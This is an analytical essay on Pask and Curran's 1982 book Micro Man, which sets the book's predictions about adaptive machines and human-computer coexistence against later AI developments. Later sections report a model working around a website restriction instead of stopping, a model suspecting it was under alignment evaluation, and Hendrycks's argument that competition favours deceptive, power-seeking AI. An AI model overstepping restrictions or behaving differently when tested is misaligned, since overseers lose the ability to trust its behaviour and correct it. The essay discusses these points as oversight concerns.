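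### Maverick machines

The book's other way of getting past serial logic is to change the machine. "Maverick machines" are working computers built on unconventional principles. The book introduces them on page 133 by claiming that you can make a computer "out of almost anything". One at the London School of Economics used coloured fluids in glass to simulate a national economy, and others computed with jets of air.

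The strangest machines used chemistry. An electric current passed through ferrous sulphate and sulphuric acid makes iron grow into branching threads, which Pask and Curran compare to the branches of a program. In 1963, R. M. Stewart of California built a more elaborate device from steel and glass spheres, with threads of silver or gold, in a chamber pressurized to 100 atmospheres. The simplest machines of this kind responded to sound, vibration and light. It was hard to say which part sensed a vibration and which part computed the response, so it became hard to distinguish programming a machine from letting it adapt.

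Pask's own maverick machine was Musicolour, a light show from the mid-1950s that responded to live music. Six filters analysed the sound from a microphone, one for types of musical attack, two for rhythm and three for pitch. Each filter fed an adaptive unit that controlled a bank of spotlights. The machine adjusted its filters to detect departures from the tune, rhythm or key the musician had established, so musicians had to keep varying their playing to get a response. Pask and Curran say that performers "became addicted" to it, but do not report how many performers used it or what they learned.

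Musicolour's adaptive units were threshold units, which the book compares to brain cells. In modern notation, a unit receives inputs x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight w that sets its importance, and compares the total with a threshold θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise

With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires when at least one input is 1. In some of the versions on page 141, the threshold rises when a unit fires often and falls when it stays inactive.

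Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University connected such units into Perceptrons, machines that learned to recognize patterns. His learning rule changed the weights when the machine made a mistake. But a single unit cannot learn to fire only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight must exceed θ but their sum must not, which is possible only if θ is negative. The unit would then fire even with both inputs off. An extra layer of units solves the problem, but in 1982 researchers had no widely used method for training one.

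### The flowering that came later

On page 110, Pask and Curran write that artificial intelligence is "about to burst into flower". The prediction seemed right at first, as companies invested heavily in expert systems during the early 1980s and Japan began a ten-year national project to build computers for logical reasoning. But expert systems were costly to maintain and failed outside their narrow fields. The market for the specialized computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and funding and interest fell.

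Neural networks took longer to succeed. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It works backwards from the network's error to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. They used units whose output changes smoothly, because with a hard threshold a small change usually leaves the output the same and so gives little guidance. Large networks became practical much later, with more data and faster chips. In 2012 one won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large language models came out of the same line of work.

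Pask and Curran were right that the field would flower, but "soon" was too optimistic. They made the prediction at the end of a chapter on organizing knowledge for computers, but the technology that succeeded most was closer to the Perceptrons in chapter 8. They deserve credit for taking such networks seriously when most of the field did not. On page 141 they write that microprocessors can "train" networks of units to form suitable connections, which is roughly how engineers make language models today.

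On page 145, Pask and Curran go further and claim that maverick machines have capabilities that "even very elaborately programmed conventional computers" cannot reproduce. For neural networks, this was wrong. The threshold rule consists of multiplying, adding and comparing, which an ordinary computer can do. Today's networks run mainly on digital silicon chips that perform thousands of these operations in parallel and keep them in step with clock signals. Pask and Curran considered networks whose units kept their own time "more interesting and fruitful". Engineers have since built chips of that kind, but the leading language models do not run on them. These models also do not need metal threads or the protein membranes that the book suggests as future materials.

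Pask and Curran could reply that a digital copy is only a model of the activity, just as a simulated storm is only a model and produces no rain. But a simulated network can actually recognize a letter. Their better point is that a chemical machine can respond to a vibration that its designer never thought to measure, while a digital computer receives only what its sensors pick up. This is a good reason to give a computer more sensors, but it does not show that it needs a different way of computing.

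## Humans and computers as two evolving species

Whatever future machines are made of, Pask and Curran expect people to live alongside them as one species alongside another. The argument they sketch in the introduction has five steps:

1. People who use a tool change their ideas, and then change the tool to match.
2. Machines can now design and build computers almost unaided.
3. Computers are therefore evolving by themselves.
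4. People and computers are therefore two species.
5. The two species will probably cooperate.

The first step is true of every tool, including the shovels and bulldozers that Pask and Curran mention, so it can't show that computers are a species. The argument therefore depends on the second step, for which they have little evidence. On page 130 they describe programs that design integrated circuits by translating symbols for the parts of a circuit into a wiring pattern, but a person has already decided what the chip is for and what its parts must do. On page 185 they concede that programs that write other programs supplement human programmers rather than replace them.

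On pages 185 and 186, Pask and Curran make a subtler argument that human control is an illusion. The leader of a programming team does not know how each programmer's work functions, and someone who gives specifications to a program that writes programs knows even less. That person can reject the result but has little idea what they are rejecting. Pask and Curran conclude: "The system controls itself." This goes too far. A client who cannot read an architect's drawings does not control where the beams go, but the client still commissioned the house.

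### Machines that help to build their successors

The second step is much closer to the truth now than in 1982. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn. Engineers still had to approve the AI-generated code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, and concluded that humans remain involved even though AI is automating some components. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Roughly one change in eight did not, which is already a good deal more independence than a program for laying out wires had.

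A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a seemingly different account. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve AI systems, a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models. The systems help design models, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process runs by itself, and he expects people to keep overseeing it. The two accounts may be compatible, since AI can contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up progress beyond its earlier trend. He was also speaking after three more models had come out.

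Outside the AI laboratories, human checking seems to limit what automation achieves. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and used differences in when firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. AI agents made coding more productive, but output did not rise to match. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Firms could remove this bottleneck by reviewing less or by having machines do the reviewing. Either would bring them closer to what Pask and Curran described, though reviewing less would give up a safeguard.

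### What sort of evolution this is

In biology, evolution by natural selection requires variation, a way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. Machines could do all the design work and still not evolve in this sense. The introduction to *Micro Man* mentions none of these conditions and instead describes feedback between people and tools, which is a looser idea.

Chapter 10 describes something like selection. On page 178, Pask and Curran argue that a culture keeps the inventions that fit it and rejects or distorts the rest. They use this to explain why engineers had mostly turned silicon chips into small versions of existing computers, even though the chips could have done stranger things. They add that a culture that has become too rigid may suddenly change completely when it absorbs one novelty too many.

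In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applies the biological conditions for natural selection to AI. AI systems differ from one another, developers copy the features of successful systems into new ones, and companies abandon systems that do badly. Machines can therefore evolve even while people do all the copying. This fixes the third step of the 1982 argument by removing the need for computers to build computers unaided.

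The repair makes cooperation look less likely, however. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that replace people, acquire influence and deceive when deception helps them. A firm that insists on slow human checks may lose to one that does not. One objection is that people are doing the selecting, and people who bred wolves into dogs got animals that suited them. Hendrycks would reply that dog breeders did not face the same competitive pressure. His argument depends on whether laws and agreements can relieve that pressure, and he recommends trying.

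### Why the two species might cooperate

Pask and Curran call cooperation "our hope — and our belief", but the introduction gives no reason for believing in it. The best reason in the book is on page 187, where they say that people are coming to depend on computer networks for survival, and that the networks had better be able to repair and redesign themselves. But this dependence is mostly one-sided, because a network that can repair itself depends less on people.

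Conversation theory suggests another reason for machines to keep humans around. If thinking improves when different points of view meet, machines would lose something by getting rid of the only minds that are not machines. But this argument is weaker if machines can supply different points of view themselves. Pask and Curran expect that they can, since their populations of computers consist of machines with different programs.

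In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

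*Micro Man* and Good both start from machines that design machines, but Good asks what happens when the machines are better at it than we are. Partners cooperate most reliably when each has something the other wants, and it is hard to say what people could still offer such machines. Good's intelligence explosion is not inevitable, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and research also needs experiments, chips and electricity, which intelligence alone does not supply. But even a slow version would leave people with less and less to bargain with, so they would have to settle the terms early or build machines that want to cooperate anyway. *Micro Man* has no proposal for building machines that want to cooperate.

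### An environment that runs itself

Pask and Curran play down the need for control. They write that by 1982 linked telephone exchanges, satellites, banks and shops already formed "one vast distributed computer", which they call the information environment. It was not yet a population in their sense, because its designers had tried to prevent conflict between its parts. They expect most of the world to live in an information society of some kind by 2000 (page 184). They also report a company's prediction that by 1983 it would be testing a protein chip with 100,000 times the capacity of any silicon chip (page 177).

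Pask and Curran argue on page 188 that it is pointless to ask whether we should hand part of our environment over to computers, because we have already done so. An airline captain, for example, sets the course and deals with emergencies but knows little about the state of the airframe at any moment. On page 215 they go further, noting that the designers of the power supply on the American East Coast understood its parts but not the whole, and that it had failed catastrophically more than once. They conclude that it may be wise to let such systems manage more of their own production and reproduction. But not understanding a system is at least as good a reason to simplify it, or to keep a way of switching parts of it off. Pask and Curran do not consider these options, and on page 216 they say it is too late to turn back.

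Chapter 11 describes what life in this environment might be like in 2000. People work at home over fibre-optic links, choose their own hours, and visit offices mainly to socialize. They order household goods through the network but still go to bookshops for pleasure. Cars largely drive themselves, and children learn facts from computers and social skills at school. Factories and farms need people only occasionally. Britain guarantees everyone an income through a negative income tax, under which the state pays people who earn too little. This explains how people without work would live, which the book's earlier discussion of jobs did not, but Pask and Curran still do not say who owns the factories. They also admit, on page 190, that they have left out nuclear war, overpopulation and racial problems.

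The description turns darker on page 197. The environment builds and designs itself, and nobody understands its circuits. Gordon and Susan, the fictional versions of the authors, belong to a union of information scientists who are politely called its consultants but are increasingly its servants. The union has adopted four codes to preserve human values:

- People must share some concepts.
- They must keep creating new ones.
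- They must have enough privacy to remain distinct individuals.
- Ideas must not become rigid faster than new ones appear.

The codes are the book's main proposal for steering the machines, and Pask and Curran say our survival may depend on such laws (p. 218). Yet they also expect the union's members to become mere natural historians of the environment "very soon" (p. 198). They do not explain how people who can only observe a system would make it obey a code.

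### The worst futures

Pask and Curran test the codes on several imagined societies, which they call "informed prophecies" (p. 200). In the first, a movement for total openness wins power in Europe. It bans walls that block communication, and later governments give electric shocks to people who do not share their secrets. By 2026 everyone is so alike that nobody has anything left to say. The scene is a satire on the idea, central to conversation theory, that people who agree about everything can no longer communicate.

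In the second society, children and then adults become addicted to microcomputers. They eat in their dens, play abstract games and rarely answer questions. When an interviewer mentions a café round the corner, one of them takes "corner" as a term in geometry. Pask and Curran judge that this society follows the codes on sharing, creation and privacy and fails only on balance. That judgment seems generous, given that these people have almost stopped talking. It also shows that the codes protect the circulation of ideas but not people's wellbeing, safety or freedom to leave.

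The third society resembles an anthill. Its cell dwellers chatter constantly and handle scraps of business but never decide anything. They say that knowledge is in their environment, not in themselves. Another group has adapted to pure movement, and asking its members about anything is useless.

Micro Man presents its grimmest possibility almost as a joke. On pages 205 and 206, an archaeologist writing in 2970 remarks that the cheapest component for an information environment was the human being, "virtually costless" if engineered to eat less and take up less room. She adds that there is evidence some civilizations acted on this. People have become parts, which someone or something has made cheaper, though no machine in the passage hates anyone. This is close to Hendrycks's worry about competition, but Pask and Curran drop it after a paragraph.

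The last future, set in 2120, is the one Pask and Curran believe in. People's minds are spread across the network, several minds can share one brain, and a woman called Anna makes love to partners elsewhere in Europe without moving. Nobody has to live in the new way, so she also flies to Acapulco for dinner. Chapter 12 supports this future by proposing that minds could soon live and change in the information environment "without loss of personality" (page 209). It does not explain what would make the mind in the network the same person as the one in the brain.

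The same chapter also changes the definition of consciousness from a system's ability to hold a model of itself (chapter 3) to the coordination of units that could run independently, each with its own clock (page 210). More coordination means more consciousness. This definition makes it easier, perhaps too easy, to think of the network as a mind. On page 172, Pask and Curran describe the world's stock exchanges as a linked system and say that we no longer know who controls it. Trading on these exchanges is considerably coordinated, but few people would call the market conscious.

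Pask and Curran mention machines "beyond our control" that work against our interests. Their whole response, on page 209, is "We do not deny these possibilities, but we believe they can be avoided."

### Assuming that computers mean no harm

Pask and Curran take the danger more seriously in Chapter 2. On page 42, they set out the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction. A robot must not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders that do not break the first law, and must protect itself if that breaks neither of the others. Minsky doubted that anyone could soon build such rules in, because a microprocessor would have to recognize a human being and understand what counts as harm. Long before engineers managed that, they might have machines with many layers of interacting programs that they could not fully understand or control. He therefore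 warned that the first smart machines might be "psychotic".

The first half of Minsky's difficulty, getting a machine to understand harm, has largely been solved. A language model can explain what would hurt someone and why. The second half, getting the machine to avoid harm, remains. A machine that can explain harm may still cause it, and engineers cannot yet interpret most of what happens inside a large network.

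Pask and Curran respond that perhaps the only sensible course is to treat computers as we treat other people, and assume they mean us no harm until the opposite is proven. Their point about fear is reasonable, because well-designed computer systems often control dangerous processes more safely than tired or panicking humans do. But their advice concerns intentions, and a machine can do harm without having any. The book's own example is a factory robot in Japan that killed Kenji Urada, a worker who had climbed over its safety fence to repair it (pages 32 to 36). Pask and Curran rightly say that there was no malice, but the company still put man-high fences round two other robots.

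Anthropic faced a similar choice in 2026. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could do without first deciding whether the model meant any harm.

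Proof of harmful intent may also be hard to get. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96 per cent of cases. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model suspects it is being tested, even though that suspicion is not a sign of bad intentions. People who follow the advice on page 42 could therefore go on presuming innocence for a long time because their tests cannot settle the matter. A better rule would let a machine do more as evidence of its reliability builds up, and would consider how much damage a mistake could cause.

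### Work that needs sympathy

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the ELIZA program, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that researchers should not try to automate tasks that depend on understanding between people, even if machines could do them safely. His main example was psychotherapy. He thought it obscene for a machine to simulate sympathy, and was appalled that people believed ELIZA was helping them.

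Pask and Curran reply on page 40 by asking whether it is wrong to refuse people the program's help if it really does help them, however it does so. They do not quite answer, but on page 41 they say that insisting on computers remaining tools would deny us "some hugely enriching possibilities".

Researchers can test whether such a program helps. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They offered a chatbot called Therabot to 106 of them and put the other 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. Anxiety and concerns related to eating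 disorders also improved more in the Therabot group.

This is good evidence that a purpose-built chatbot can do more for people than leaving them on a waiting list, where many of them are. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, and staff supervised the conversations. It supports Pask and Curran on the practical question but does not refute Weizenbaum, who objected to the pretence. Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. A supporter could see that bond as part of the treatment, though Weizenbaum would probably have called it the delusion he was warning about. Making sure people know they are talking to a machine would meet some of his objection, but ELIZA's users often knew that and confided in it anyway.

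### The common sense of a five-year-old

On page 46, Pask and Curran suggest a different test for deciding what work to give machines. They expect that no machine will have the common sense of a five-year-old for many years, and ask what we would entrust to a child of that age. They add that a lot of work requires less intelligence than that.

The prediction of "many years" was right. A well-known test of common sense is named after Terry Winograd, who wrote the SHRDLU program. A typical item says that a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and asks what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone is no help. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Vid Kocijan and colleagues (2023) report that language models were getting more than 90 per cent of these items right by 2019, 37 years after the book, but they do not think this proved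 that the models had common sense. Today's models are far more capable, and they easily outdo a five-year-old in conversation about everyday situations.

Language models are less impressive when they control a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated humanoid robot. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. No children took part, and robots with specially trained models can do better, so the result does not place the model at any particular age. But it does make comparison with a five-year-old a poor guide to what work a machine should have. A language model can help write software for a bank, which we would not let a five-year-old do, while most five-year-olds can be trusted to fetch a cup from the next room.
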